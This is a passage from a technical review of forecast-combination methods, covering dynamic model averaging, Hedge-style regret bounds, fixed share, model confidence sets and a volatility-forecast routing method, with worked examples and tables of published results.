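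Because the sum is in logs, a long lead can push the losing model's probability extremely close to zero. The weekly rule's odds double on an average mild day. If the two models started even and neither revised its error variance, then after eight mild months the regression would need 17 days of average hot-season errors to take the lead. Raftery and colleagues set $c$ to 0.001 divided by the number of models, to stop a few odd observations from taking a probability to zero. This keeps the regression's probability at about 0.1% through the mild season, and the regression then takes the lead in two days. So for this utility, $c$ speeds up the response more than the forgetting factor does.

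The same concentration of weight makes the combined forecast less accurate than it could be while conditions are stable. In mild months the weekly rule gets almost all the weight, and the combined forecast has an average squared error of about 1.0. If the two models' errors are unrelated, giving the weekly rule a weight of 0.8 would reduce that error to 0.8, and discounted inverse-error weights would come close to this. Dynamic model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the right one, and these weights can be quite different from those that minimize the combined forecast's error.

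At the rolling mill, the thickness gauge sits beyond the rollers, so each reading arrives 24 samples late. During samples 26 to 200, when the process was unstable, the best of three existing models had an average squared error of 77.5. A dynamic average of the three had 76.1, and one of 17 models, covering every combination of four inputs, had 68.9. Over the remaining 18,858 samples, the errors were 20.7, 20.7 and 20.6. Averaging the three models was therefore at least as accurate as knowing the best one in advance. The larger pool was clearly more accurate only during the 175 unstable samples, which came from a single strip. Raftery and colleagues suggest that simple models help early on, before there is enough data to estimate complex ones.

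### Averaging or selecting

Dynamic model selection uses the same probabilities but forecasts with only the most probable model. It works like rolling best, except that it gradually gives older outcomes less weight instead of using a window, and it scores models by predictive likelihood instead of squared error. In one of Raftery and colleagues' simulations, the model that generated the data changed at sample 12,000. The correct model had the highest probability for 69% of the samples before the change and 65% after it, so selection would have used a wrong model about a third of the time.

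In *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging* (2011; journal version 2012), Koop and Korobilis compared averaging with selection on quarterly US inflation. They built a model from every subset of 14 possible predictors, including unemployment, interest rates and a survey of expected inflation, which gave 16,384 models. Each model's coefficients could also drift, with their own forgetting factor. The table shows squared errors from 1970 to 2008 for inflation in the GDP deflator, a broad price index, and only the ratios between them matter.

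| Method | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, both factors 0.99 | 14.60 | 18.60 | 25.42 |
| Selection, both factors 0.99 | 15.78 | 19.97 | 26.65 |
| Averaging, both factors 0.95 | 14.96 | 17.06 | 21.38 |
| Selection, both factors 0.95 | 13.80 | 15.24 | 22.09 |
| Bayesian model averaging, no forgetting | 15.60 | 20.20 | 29.99 |
| Regression on all predictors, last 40 quarters | 16.65 | 18.68 | 23.63 |
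| Random walk | 19.00 | 28.96 | 53.30 |

With slow forgetting, averaging beat selection at every horizon. With fast forgetting, selection won at one quarter and one year. Results for a second price index were similar, except that selection with fast forgetting won at all three horizons. A likely reason is that a forgetting factor of 0.95 keeps spreading probability back over thousands of poor models, which dilutes the average but does not affect a forecast from only the most probable model.

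Letting the choice of model change quickly helped more than letting the coefficients change quickly. At one quarter ahead, selection had a squared error of 12.81 with a factor of 0.95 for the models and 0.99 for the coefficients. Swapping the two factors raised the error to 16.06. The useful predictors changed over time. The survey of expected inflation had little weight in the 1970s but became the dominant predictor after the mid-1980s, while the Treasury bill rate abruptly lost its importance around 1980. At one quarter ahead, the probabilities implied an average of three or fewer predictors at a time.

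The gains depend on the setting. Koop and Korobilis found that 0.95 suited this period only by running the whole test, so a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to use it. With the standard 0.99, averaging was less accurate two years ahead than the plain 40-quarter regression. It was also less accurate, both one quarter and two years ahead, than a version of Bayesian model averaging with different prior assumptions and no forgetting. The comparison also omits the equal-weighted average, a benchmark that estimated weights often fail to beat.

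Dynamic averaging was more accurate than the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts one quarter ahead. Its average absolute error, relative to that of a random walk, was 0.80 or 0.77, depending on the forgetting factor, compared with 0.91 for the staff. One year ahead, the staff's relative error was 0.84, while dynamic averaging had 0.94 with slow forgetting and 0.83 with fast. Koop and Korobilis also favour averaging because policymakers may dislike a forecasting model that keeps switching.

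### Carrying forward only the plausible models

Thirty predictors have more than a billion subsets, too many models to update. Most have probabilities near zero and contribute almost nothing to the forecast. *Dynamic model averaging in large model spaces using dynamic Occam's window* (Onorante and Raftery, 2016) keeps only the models whose probability is at least a fraction $C$ of the most probable model's. Early work on static models used $C=1/20$. With that value, if the most probable model has a probability of 0.30, a model needs at least 0.015 to stay.

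In each period, the forecaster

1. forecasts with the models in the current set;
2. expands the set with their neighbours, the models that have one predictor more or one fewer;
3. updates all the probabilities when the outcome arrives;
4. drops every model that falls below the threshold.

The expansion step lets a discarded model return. The routing set is larger when the evidence does not clearly favor one model, because more models pass the threshold. Model confidence sets also keep the models still in contention, but they rely on tests of the losses.

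For 45 periods and 30 predictors, updating every model takes about 48 billion basic estimations. Updating a set that averages 10,000 models takes about 10 million, even though the forecaster must fit newly added models from the start of the data. Onorante and Raftery applied the method to current-quarter GDP growth in the euro area, where it compared well with other methods.

They assume that the right model moves only a short distance at a time, which may not hold after a break. A model with three predictors is six steps away from a model with three different ones, so with quarterly data the search could take a year and a half, or longer if the models in between forecast badly and drop out of the set. A forecaster who expects old regimes to return could keep the models that did best in them in the set, regardless of their current probability.

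### Weights that reward disagreement

Bayesian model probabilities tend to concentrate on one model even when every model in the pool is wrong. Terui and van Dijk instead let the weights drift over time. *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics* (Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) describes dynamic model averaging as a similar but faster method.

Luo, Kang and Luo (2025), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, give each model a hidden score that drifts over time, and convert the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A particle filter tracks the scores by simulating many possible paths for them, checking how well each path's combination fits the latest outcome, and giving more influence to the paths that fit well. They add a diversity term that raises a model's weight when its forecasts differ from those of the other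 models. The forecasts are available before the outcome, so the term uses no future information.

On monthly Brent crude oil prices, a volatile series with structural breaks, the method beat both Bayesian model averaging and the same time-varying weights without the diversity term at every horizon. This result rests on one price series. In a simulation with no correct model in the pool, the version without the term settled on one candidate as if it were the true model, while the new version gave the highest weights to the two best candidates. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the term could favour a model that differs from the others because it is bad, and they estimate the term's strength from the data.

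### Exponential weights and regret

Computer scientists call the models experts and ask how well a forecaster can do if nothing at all is known about how the outcomes arise. In the basic method, known as exponential weights or Hedge, each weight shrinks according to the model's latest loss $\ell_{i,t}$:

$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{j,t}}}.$$

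The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights react to each outcome. If the loss is the negative log predictive likelihood and $\eta=1$, the weight update is exactly the Bayesian update.

Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, and the forecaster's loss is the weighted average of the models' losses, the regret after $T$ rounds with $K$ models satisfies

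$$R_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term comes from starting without knowing which model is best, and the second comes from reacting to individual losses. The best choice of $\eta$ gives a bound of $\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the weights. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The bound grows slowly with the number of models. Over 365 days, it is 21.9 for 14 models and 35.5 for 1,000.

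For squared error the result is stronger. Suppose no forecast ever misses by more than $B$. Then $e^{-\eta(y-f)^2}$ is a concave function of the forecast $f$ as long as $\eta \le 1/(2B^2)$, so the combined forecast's loss on any day is at most

$$-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_i w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}.$$

Summing these terms over time cancels everything except the starting weights and the total losses, so the regret is at most $\ln K/\eta$, or $2B^2\ln K$, however long forecasting continues. By the same reasoning, the total log score of Bayesian model averaging without forgetting is never more than $\ln K$ below the best model's, even if all the models are wrong.

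### What the guarantee is worth to a small utility

If none of the utility's three models ever misses by more than 10 GW, the total regret is at most 220, or 0.60 a day over one year. The network, the year's best model, had an average squared error of 3.00, so the guarantee is only that the forecaster's average loss will be at most about 3.60. That is barely better than the 3.67 of the weekly rule, the worst model in the pool. In the same example, the equal average had a loss of 1.11 when the models' errors were unrelated and 3.06 when they moved together, though it has no such guarantee.

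A worst-case bound limits how much worse a method can do than a chosen benchmark. It does not estimate the expected loss, and two methods with the same bound can differ widely in accuracy. The guarantee also depends on the benchmark. Qian and colleagues recommend treating the equal average as a fourth model, which raises the total regret bound from 220 to 277, or 0.76 a day. But if the models' errors are unrelated, the guaranteed maximum loss falls from 3.60 to 1.87, because the benchmark now includes the average.

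The safe learning rate is also low, at 0.005 with $B=10$. In hot weather, the regression's weight therefore gains on the weekly rule's by only about 0.035 a day on the log scale. It gains about 3.6 a day under the Bayesian update, which takes the models' stated error variances as correct. A forecaster who guards against errors of 10 GW every day thus learns about a hundred times more slowly than one who believes such errors are rare. But if the stated variances are wrong, the faster update can move most of the weight to the wrong model after a single bad day.

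### Following a best model that changes

Exponential weights compete with one model held for the whole period, a poor benchmark when the ranking changes. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share method, from 1998, competes with a sequence of models. After the exponential update has produced weights $v_{i,t}$, the forecaster takes a small share $s$ of the total and divides it equally:

$$w_{i,t+1} = (1-s)\,v_{i,t} + \frac{s}{K}.$$

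No model's weight can then fall too low to recover. The constant $c$ in dynamic model averaging has the same effect. If $\alpha$ is 1, the prediction step is a fixed-share step with $s$ close to 0.001.

Compared with the best sequence that changes model $m$ times, the regret for squared error is at most

$$\frac1\eta\left[(m+1)\ln K + m\ln\frac1s + (T-1-m)\ln\frac{1}{1-s}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets comes from having to identify the best model in each of the $m+1$ stretches, and the other two come from having to identify when the switches happen. The table gives the value in brackets over 365 days, with $s$ set to $m/(T-1)$, the best choice if the number of switches is known.

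| Models in the pool | No switches | Two switches | Ten switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.6 | 20.3 | 74.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 33.1 | 121.8 |

Each switch raises the bound much more than an extra model does. For the utility, with three models and two switches a year, the bound is 8.6 a day in the first year. It is still about 8 after ten years, because there are two more switches every year. The best sequence has an average loss of only 1.33, so the bound is no practical help, although the method may do far better than the bound.

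The formula adds the full $\ln K$ at every switch, even when the switch is back to a model that was best before. Yoav Freund asked whether a forecaster could avoid this, and Olivier Bousquet and Manfred Warmuth answered in 2002, in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*. Suppose the best sequence uses only $n$ different models. Identifying those models adds $\ln\binom{K}{n}$ once, and each stretch then adds only $\ln n$. For ten years of daily forecasts, 1,000 models and 20 switches between the same two models, the value in brackets would fall from 269 to 152.

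Bousquet and Warmuth's method divides the small share in proportion to each model's average past weight instead of equally. If the share is 0.1% and the pool holds 1,000 models, an equal division gives each model one part in a million of the total weight. Under their method, a model that held all the weight during a third of the past gets about 333 parts in a million. This saves last summer's winner more than a day and a half of catching up at the Bayesian rate of 3.6 a day, and more than five months at the slow, safe rate.

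The proven bound is higher than the ideal count because it counts the dates of the switches twice. In the example with 20 switches, this raises the total to 276, slightly above the total for ordinary fixed share. If the switches come every 20 days instead, the bound is about 20% lower than for fixed share. The proof therefore supports remembering earlier winners when the pool is large and switches are frequent. For a pool of 14 models and two seasons a year, the reason to remember them is practical, in that the weights return to an earlier winner faster.

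### Tests of the updating rules

*From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026; first posted December 2025) compares several of these rules with simple averages. The most extreme rule, follow-the-leader, always uses the model with the lowest total loss so far, which corresponds to an infinite learning rate. It has no worst-case protection. If two closely matched models take turns being right, and the current leader is always the one about to fail, follow-the-leader loses every round while each model loses only half of them.

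With random losses and one model that is truly best on average, the rule is safer. Ballarin and colleagues prove that if the best model's expected loss is lower than any other's by a gap $\Delta$, and the losses are independent over time, the expected regret is at most

$$2 + \frac{2\ln K + 4}{\Delta^2}.$$

The regret bound does not grow with time, but with 1,000 models and a gap of 0.1 it is about 1,784. This is uninformative over 48 rounds with losses between 0 and 1, because no forecaster's regret could exceed 48. The paper also derives bounds for losses that depend on earlier ones. These bounds rise steeply as the dependence gets stronger, but the regret measured in the simulations hardly changed.

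Their main simulations use a target that depends equally on 30 predictors. Each model is a regression on a random subset of them, fitted once and kept fixed for 1,000 test periods. In half of the designs, the pool also contains a perfect model with all 30 predictors and the true coefficients. The table gives squared error relative to that of the model that turned out best, with 300 training observations. The last column covers pools in which every model uses only five predictors. The Hedge variants differ in their learning rate, which stays constant, decreases on a fixed schedule, or, in AdaHedge, adapts to the losses.

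| Method | Perfect model in the pool | No perfect model | No perfect model, five predictors each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.271 | 0.999 | 0.974 |
| Weights from rolling errors | 1.248 | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| Follow-the-leader | 1.010 | 1.028 | 1.031 |
| Hedge, constant rate | 1.009 | 1.011 | 1.014 |
| Hedge, decreasing rate | 1.009 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| AdaHedge | 1.009 | 0.991 | 0.988 |

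If one model is clearly best, averaging gives weight to worse models, and any rule that finds the best one easily beats it. If each model contains information the others lack, averaging beats even the best of them, and follow-the-leader is the worst method in the table. AdaHedge was close to the best in the first two columns and 2.6% behind in the third, so a method can have low regret against the best single model and still lose to a simple average. Because the simulated process never changes, the table measures how well these rules find a good model or mixture, but not how well they switch to a new one.

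Ballarin and colleagues also forecast US GDP growth for the 48 quarters from 2008 to 2019. Each pool had 1,000 echo state networks, which are neural networks with random internal connections and a trained output layer. The benchmark was the single network with the lowest error in validation tests on earlier data. Across 16 designs, each repeated with 100 new pools, follow-the-leader's average squared error was 1.5% to 31% lower than the benchmark's, and AdaHedge's was 2% to 30% lower. The simple average was worse than the benchmark in all 16. In some designs, a fifth of the networks had such strong penalties on their coefficients that their forecasts were close to zero, so the simple average was bound to do badly.

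The repetitions drew new networks but used the same 48 outcomes, so they provide little evidence about other periods. The weights suggest that the rules mostly corrected a poor initial choice. In one design, the leader stopped changing within a year and stayed the same until 2019, and AdaHedge put over 80% of its weight on five of the 1,000 networks. In another, the leader kept changing until 2012 and then stayed the same.

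## Which models are still in contention: confidence sets and routing sets

The updating rules leave most models with very little weight, but they don't test whether those models are really worse than the rest. A forecaster who wants a shorter list can instead remove only the models that the evidence has ruled out. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, developed a procedure for this. It starts with the whole pool and repeats two steps:

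1. Test the hypothesis that all the remaining models have the same expected loss.
2. If the test rejects this, remove the model with the worst relative record and test again.

The procedure ends the first time the test does not reject. The models still in the pool form the model confidence set.

### The test and its guarantee

For each pair of models $i$ and $j$, the test divides the average loss difference $\bar d_{ij}$ by its standard error, as the Diebold-Mariano test does. It then takes the largest ratio:

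$$t_{ij} = \frac{\bar d_{ij}}{\text{s.e.}(\bar d_{ij})}, \qquad T = \max_{i,j}|t_{ij}|.$$

A pool of fourteen models has 91 pairs, so one large ratio may be luck. To see how large $T$ gets by luck alone, the tester shifts the loss differences so that all the models are equally accurate on average, then redraws blocks of consecutive dates many times. At the 10% level, the test rejects if the real $T$ is larger than the values of $T$ from 90% of the redrawn records. After a rejection, the tester removes the model with the higher average loss in the pair with the largest ratio.

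Let $\mathcal M^*$ be the model or models with the lowest expected loss, and $\widehat{\mathcal M}$ the set that the procedure returns. At level $\alpha$, in large samples,

$$P(\mathcal M^* \subseteq \widehat{\mathcal M}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If many forecasters applied the procedure at the 10% level to separate records from the same conditions, at least 90% of their sets would contain every best model. This does not mean any particular member has a 90% chance of being best. The guarantee does not limit how many poor models stay in the set, and it applies only to the models in the pool and the chosen loss.

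Running many tests in a row does not raise the chance of a false rejection here, as it normally would, because the procedure stops at the first test that fails to reject. With enough data, it removes the worse models first, so it can remove a best model only after all the worse ones are gone. The chance that the test wrongly rejects at that point is at most $\alpha$.

Each model also gets a p-value and belongs to the set if that value is at least $\alpha$. A model's p-value is the largest from any test up to and including the one that removed it. In an example from Hansen and colleagues, the tests that removed the second and third models had p-values of 0.04 and 0.02. The third model's p-value is 0.04, because with $\alpha$ at 0.04 or below, testing would have stopped before the third test. Researchers often report the set at two confidence levels. *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive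 Expectile Models* (2026), a study of extreme losses in financial markets, marks the models in the 90% set (p-values of at least 0.10) and those in the 75% set (at least 0.25). The 75% set is smaller because a lower confidence level makes it easier to remove models.

*Model selection confidence sets for time series models with applications to electricity* (2026) constructs a set of the models that tests cannot distinguish from the process that generated the data. This set is based on fit, so it differs from Hansen and colleagues' similarly named set, which is based on loss.

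### Why noisy data leave many models

Hansen and colleagues simulated 100 models over 250 dates, with expected losses spaced evenly from best to worst. The table gives the average number of models in the 90% confidence set. The first column is the gap in expected loss between the best and worst models, in standard deviations of a single date's loss.

| Gap between best and worst | Unrelated losses | Losses with a correlation of 0.95 |
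|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| 0.32 | 59.9 | 15.0 |
| 0.63 | 32.3 | 7.9 |
| 1.26 | 17.0 | 4.0 |

When the models differed, the set contained the best one at least 97% of the time, but it often contained dozens of others. The set is much smaller when the models' losses are correlated, because the difference between two models' losses then varies less. The set therefore tends to keep models with unrelated errors, which helps a forecaster who averages the remaining models, since averaging gains more from such models. This benefit shrinks as data accumulate, because the test eventually removes every model that is worse than the best, however useful it would be in an average.

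Small differences take a long time to detect. In another simulation, nine of the ten models were worse than the best by a fifth of a standard deviation, and removing them all took about 800 observations. That is a little over two years of daily data or 200 years of quarterly data.

Hansen and colleagues also applied the procedure to forecasts of US inflation. The set contained relatively few models in the early period, when inflation was volatile and the differences between models were clear. The later period was calmer and provided less information about which model was best. A forecast that repeated last month's inflation was outside the set in both periods, but one that repeated the past year's inflation had the lowest squared error in the later period. A small change in how a simple model is defined can therefore greatly affect how well it performs.

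### When relative accuracy changes

The guarantee assumes that the expected loss difference between any two models stays the same throughout the record. The losses themselves may change, for example if a storm season adds the same amount to every model's loss. A change of regime breaks the assumption because it alters the differences.

The small utility's three models show the effect. If their errors are normal and independent, the largest ratio over a full year is between the weekly rule and the network. Their average squared errors differ by 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.49, which gives a ratio of 1.4. The test rejects at the 10% level only when the ratio reaches about 2, so all three models typically stay in the set. But in the eight mild months alone, the weekly rule beats each of the others with a ratio of about 7 or more, and in the hot months it is clearly the worst. The full-year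 set is wide because these large seasonal differences offset each other.

A rolling window reduces this problem but leaves fewer losses, which widens the set again. Another approach is to make the comparison depend on conditions, as Giacomini and White's test does. Li, Liao and Quaedvlieg (2020), in *Conditional Superior Predictive Ability*, ask whether model $i$ has an expected loss no higher than any rival $j$ at every value $x$ of some condition $X_t$, such as the level of market volatility:

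$$E[L^j_t - L^i_t \mid X_t = x] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } j \text{ and } x.$$

Their confidence set contains every model for which the data do not reject this. In their application to US inflation, four machine-learning methods were almost indistinguishable on average, but the conditional test separated them. One of them, bagging, did very badly when economic uncertainty and several other conditions were at their extremes. In an application to share-price volatility, the model that was generally best on average sometimes lost to much simpler ones in certain market conditions.

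This standard is very hard to meet when the models' rankings change with conditions. Each of the utility's models has a rival that beats it in one season or the other, so with enough data the set would be empty. The utility would then know not to rely on one model all year, but it still wouldn't know which models to use in June.

### Updating the set as data arrive

Hansen and colleagues' guarantee also holds only for a single analysis of a record whose length the forecaster fixed in advance. Forecasters usually check their models every week or month and may act on what they see, so a good model has more chances to be removed by bad luck. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for all dates together, under which the chance that the set ever leaves out a best model is at most $\alpha$.

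Arnold and colleagues treat each test as a betting game. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 and bets against the claim that model $i$ is at least as good as model $j$. After each outcome, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by $1+\lambda d_{ij,t}$, where $d_{ij,t}$ is the loss of $i$ minus the loss of $j$ and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. Reaching 10 at any time is therefore evidence against model $i$ at the 10% level. With losses between 0 and 1 and $\lambda=0.25$, the wealth would reach 10 in 94 days if model $i$ did worse than model $j$ by 0.1 every day. To get the final set, they average the wealth over a model's rivals and correct for the number of models.

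Confidence sets that can be checked at any time tend to be larger. In a simulation with 49 forecasters, only one of them perfect, the set still contained 8.4 forecasters on average after 1,000 dates, and it never dropped the perfect one in 1,000 runs. Hansen and colleagues' procedure generally gave smaller sets when applied sequentially to the same data, but these contained the best forecaster only about 80% of the time instead of 90%.

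Arnold and colleagues also distinguish three meanings of "best". A model can have the lowest expected loss on every date, the lowest average loss up to every date, or the lowest average loss up to today. Only the third allows the best model to change over time, and it reacts slowly. In one of their simulations, one forecaster has a constant bias, one improves and one gets worse. The constant forecaster becomes the most accurate on day 76 and the improving one on day 256, but they do not have the lowest average loss since the start until days 154 and 550, respectively. A set based on averages to date can therefore be valid but months too late for someone choosing a model for tomorrow's forecast.

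In practice, models that drop out of contention can return. Arnold and colleagues compared nine wind-gust forecasting methods, eight of which used statistical correction, at 166 German weather stations from 2016 to 2023. The weather service made three major changes to its underlying weather model during that time. At 55 stations, some methods that had dropped out of the confidence set returned towards the end of the period. At another 55, at least one method repeatedly left and re-entered. In the average over all stations, methods that left the set never returned.

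They also examined six weekly forecasts of US deaths from Covid-19. Two of these were combinations, one of all the models submitted to a public archive and one of the ten with the best scores over the previous twelve weeks. Both stayed in the set throughout, and the test found no significant difference between them. Any advantage from picking the ten best was too small to detect in almost four years, though the test is conservative and could have missed a real one.

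### Averaging only the survivors

A model confidence set can also be used to choose which models to average. Samuels and Sekkel (2013), in *Forecasting with Many Models*, tested this on US economic data from 1974 to 2010 with 126 models, each using past values of the variable being forecast and one other predictor. At each date they built a confidence set from the last 20 quarters of forecast errors and averaged the forecasts of the models in it with equal weights. They compared this with averaging the 10% of models with the lowest recent squared errors. The table gives average squared errors for forecasts one year ahead.

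| Variable | All 126 models | Best 10% | Confidence-set survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 4.50 | 3.80 | 3.01 |
| Industrial production | 26.08 | 22.12 | 22.32 |
| Employment | 2.57 | 2.02 | 2.19 |
| Housing starts | 468 | 361 | 373 |
| GDP price index | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.33 |

Both filters beat the average of all the models for all five variables. The confidence set did better than the fixed share for GDP and prices and slightly worse for the other three, so the evidence supports filtering in general more strongly than filtering by statistical significance. After filtering, weighting the remaining models by their past errors barely improved the forecasts.

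Samuels and Sekkel chose both cutoffs after looking at results for the whole period, which makes the gains look larger than a forecaster could have expected. The choice mattered less for the confidence set, because a wide range of cutoffs gave similar results. When they discarded a fixed share of the models instead, the gains were large only if that share was between 80% and 95%.

The best p-value cutoffs for the confidence set were between 30% and 60%. The table uses 50%, which gives only 50% confidence, much lower than is normally reported. A cutoff of 1% removed so few models that the average barely changed. The usual cutoffs guard against dropping the best model, but when several similar models remain, losing it probably does less harm to the average than keeping dozens of poor ones. With only 20 quarters of overlapping year-ahead errors, the large-sample guarantee is doubtful anyway,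 and the procedure works here more as a flexible rule for trimming.

The gains also depended on the period. Before 1985, filtering with the confidence set reduced the squared error for GDP from 9.39 to 3.88. From 1985 to mid-2007, when the economy was calmer and harder to predict, filtering reduced the error only from 2.25 to 1.94 and made forecasts of housing starts slightly worse.

In simulations with 50 unrelated predictors, filtering with the confidence set did not help when all the predictors were equally useful, but it reduced the squared error by up to 17% when a few contained nearly all the information. When the predictors shared common factors, the fixed 10% rule usually did better than the confidence set.

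Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, used the same filter for estimates of Singapore's current-quarter GDP growth. Combining the models that passed it reduced errors more than the strong individual models had. The estimates cover only 26 quarters, with the pandemic in the middle.

### How Zhong builds a routing set

Zhong chooses models separately for each day instead of once for the whole record. The models forecast the next day's variance, a measure of how much a price moves, for six exchange-traded funds. Three of the funds hold US shares, and the others hold emerging-market shares, gold and long-term US government bonds. Nobody can observe the true variance, so Zhong estimates it from the range of each day's prices.

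The pool has five models:

- HAR-RV, a regression on average volatility over recent days, weeks and months
- GARCH-t, in which a large price move raises the forecast variance for some time afterwards
- FIGARCH, a version of GARCH in which the effect of a large move fades more slowly
- GRU, a small neural network that reads the data in sequence
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees.

**Loss.** Zhong scores forecasts with QLIKE, a standard loss for variance. For an outcome $y$ and a forecast $\hat y$,

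$$\text{QLIKE} = \frac{y}{\hat y} - \ln\frac{y}{\hat y} - 1.$$

QLIKE is zero for a perfect forecast and depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the true variance. A forecast of half the true variance has a loss of 0.31, and a forecast of twice the true variance has a loss of 0.19, so forecasting too low has a larger loss than forecasting too high by the same factor. Despite this asymmetry, the forecast with the lowest expected QLIKE is the mean of the possible outcomes.

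Zhong adds a penalty for forecasting too low, calculated by dividing the shortfall by the outcome and squaring the result. This adds 0.25 to the loss of the forecast that was half the true value and nothing to the one that was double. With the penalty, the best forecast is higher than the mean. That suits a risk manager who loses more from unexpected turbulence than from unnecessary caution, though Zhong notes that it may be wrong for anyone who finds both errors equally harmful.

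A model's **excess loss** $R$ on a given day is its loss minus the loss of that day's best model. Its score is a weighted average of its excess losses over the last 252 trading days, about one year. Subtracting the best model's loss lowers every model's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. The subtraction matters only when the method compares today's scores with scores from other dates.

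**Recency and similarity.** The weight on a past day $s$ in the score for day $t$ is proportional to

$$2^{-(t-s)/63} \times \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_t-z_s\|^2}{1.5^2}\right).$$

The first factor halves the weight every 63 trading days. In the second, $z$ holds six standardised measures of market conditions, including the VIX (an index of the volatility implied by option prices), recent volatility and the yield gap between risky and safe bonds. A past day that differs from today by one standard deviation in one measure keeps 64% of its weight, and a day that differs by that much in all six keeps 7%.

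This weighting suits recurring regimes, but the record covers only the past year, so it no longer includes the scores from one crisis when another comes two years later.

A model enters the routing set if its score is at or below a threshold. The threshold is a blend of two 90th percentiles, one of all recent scores and one that gives more weight to scores from similar conditions. The method then keeps at most one model in calm markets and at most two in stressed ones. If no model passes, it uses the one with the best score.

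The blended forecast has two branches, which draw their models from the routing set. The calm branch may use GRU, HAR-RV or XGBoost, and the stress branch may use GARCH-t, FIGARCH or HAR-RV. If the routing set contains none of a branch's models, the branch uses its own top-ranked models. The calm branch takes the median of its forecasts. The stress branch takes a high percentile of its forecasts; when there are two, this is about 70% of the way from the lower to the higher.

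A stress score between 0 and 1, calculated from the six market measures, then sets each branch's weight. The rolling-best forecast also enters at this stage. The table shows the weights under Zhong's settings. A score of 0.45 corresponds to average market conditions.

| Stress score | Rolling best | Calm branch | Stress branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 71% | 26% | 2% |
| 0.45 | 52% | 28% | 19% |
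| 0.80 | 8% | 14% | 77% |

Finally, if the stress score is at least 0.65 or the routed models disagree widely, the method raises any forecast below HAR-RV's to match it.

### Results for six funds

Zhong tested the method on 2,219 trading days per fund, from March 2017 to December 2025. The table gives the median QLIKE across the six funds.

| Method | All days | Low volatility | Middle | High volatility |
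|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing method | 0.323 | 0.477 | 0.177 | 0.369 |
| Rolling best | 0.365 | 0.452 | 0.162 | 0.483 |
| Fixed best | 0.442 | 0.376 | 0.144 | 0.669 |
| HAR-RV alone | 0.360 | 0.445 | 0.138 | 0.457 |
| GRU alone | 0.459 | 0.236 | 0.126 | 1.001 |
| GARCH-t alone | 0.569 | 0.946 | 0.457 | 0.288 |

On high-volatility days, the routing method's loss was 24% below that of rolling best. It was 6% higher on low-volatility days and 9% higher on medium-volatility days. Over all days, the method had the lowest loss in the study, about 10% below HAR-RV alone, which did slightly better than rolling best.

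The table seems to show that perfect routing would gain far more, by using GRU on quiet days and GARCH-t on turbulent ones. Part of this contrast may come from the way Zhong grouped the days, which relies on the same measure of volatility as the outcome. If the groups use the outcome of the forecast day, any model that tends to forecast high will look good on high-volatility days and bad on the others, even if it has no skill at recognising a regime. Forecasting too low caused almost no losses on low-volatility days, which is consistent with this.

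The routing method did significantly better than rolling best at the 5% level for three of the six funds, with p-values of 0.025, 0.026 and 0.048. These are the three US share funds, whose prices tend to move together, so the results are not independent. None of the p-values would pass a simple correction for testing six funds, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. For gold and emerging-market shares, the routing method was slightly worse than rolling best, though not significantly. For the bond fund, rolling best repeatedly forecast far too low and had a very large average loss, while the routing method's average loss stayed near 0.32, but this difference was not significant either.

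### Missing the best model at little cost

The routing set left out the model that turned out best on 67% of dates, a figure Zhong calls the miss-best rate. A random choice from the five models would miss the best one 80% of the time with a set of one and 60% of the time with a set of two. The routing set therefore does little to identify the best model on a given date.

Predicting which model will be closest on a given day is very hard, because a single day's ranking depends heavily on luck. In the utility's hot months, the regression has an average squared error of 2 and the network 3. If their errors are normal and independent, the network is still closer to the outcome on 44% of days, so a forecaster who always chose the regression for its lower average squared error would miss the day's better model that often.

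A miss also adds little loss when the chosen forecast is nearly as good as the best one. A variance forecast that is 10% too low has a QLIKE of only 0.006, while one that is a third of the true value has a QLIKE of 0.90. Avoiding very bad forecasts therefore matters much more than finding the best one. Zhong measures the extra loss as selected regret, the selected models' loss minus that of the day's best model. It averaged 0.208 overall and 0.331 on high-volatility days. Zhong concludes that the method helps mainly by avoiding clearly unfavourable choices.

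That explanation is reasonable, but the figures don't establish it. Zhong describes regret as much smaller than the miss-best rate, but their sizes can't be compared because regret is a loss and the miss-best rate is a share of dates. A regret of 0.208 is also not tiny next to the final forecast's overall QLIKE of 0.323. It could still be low for a comparison made with hindsight, but Zhong does not report the regret of rolling best or of a random choice.

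### What the routing set contributes

The threshold probably removes few models. If today's scores resemble recent ones, about 90% of them fall below the 90th percentile, so four or five of the five models pass. The cap then reduces these to one or two. Most of the narrowing would therefore come from the cap, which Zhong fixed in advance, rather than from evidence about which models are competitive. Zhong does not report how often the threshold removed a model that the cap would have kept.

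The width of the set also doesn't equal the number of models behind the forecast. HAR-RV is the only model that both branches may use. When the set contains just one model and it isn't HAR-RV, one branch has to use a model from outside the set. The stress branch had no routed model on 29% of dates, and the calm branch had none on 17%. In calm markets, most of the weight goes to rolling best in any case, so we can learn little from the results there about a routing set of width one.

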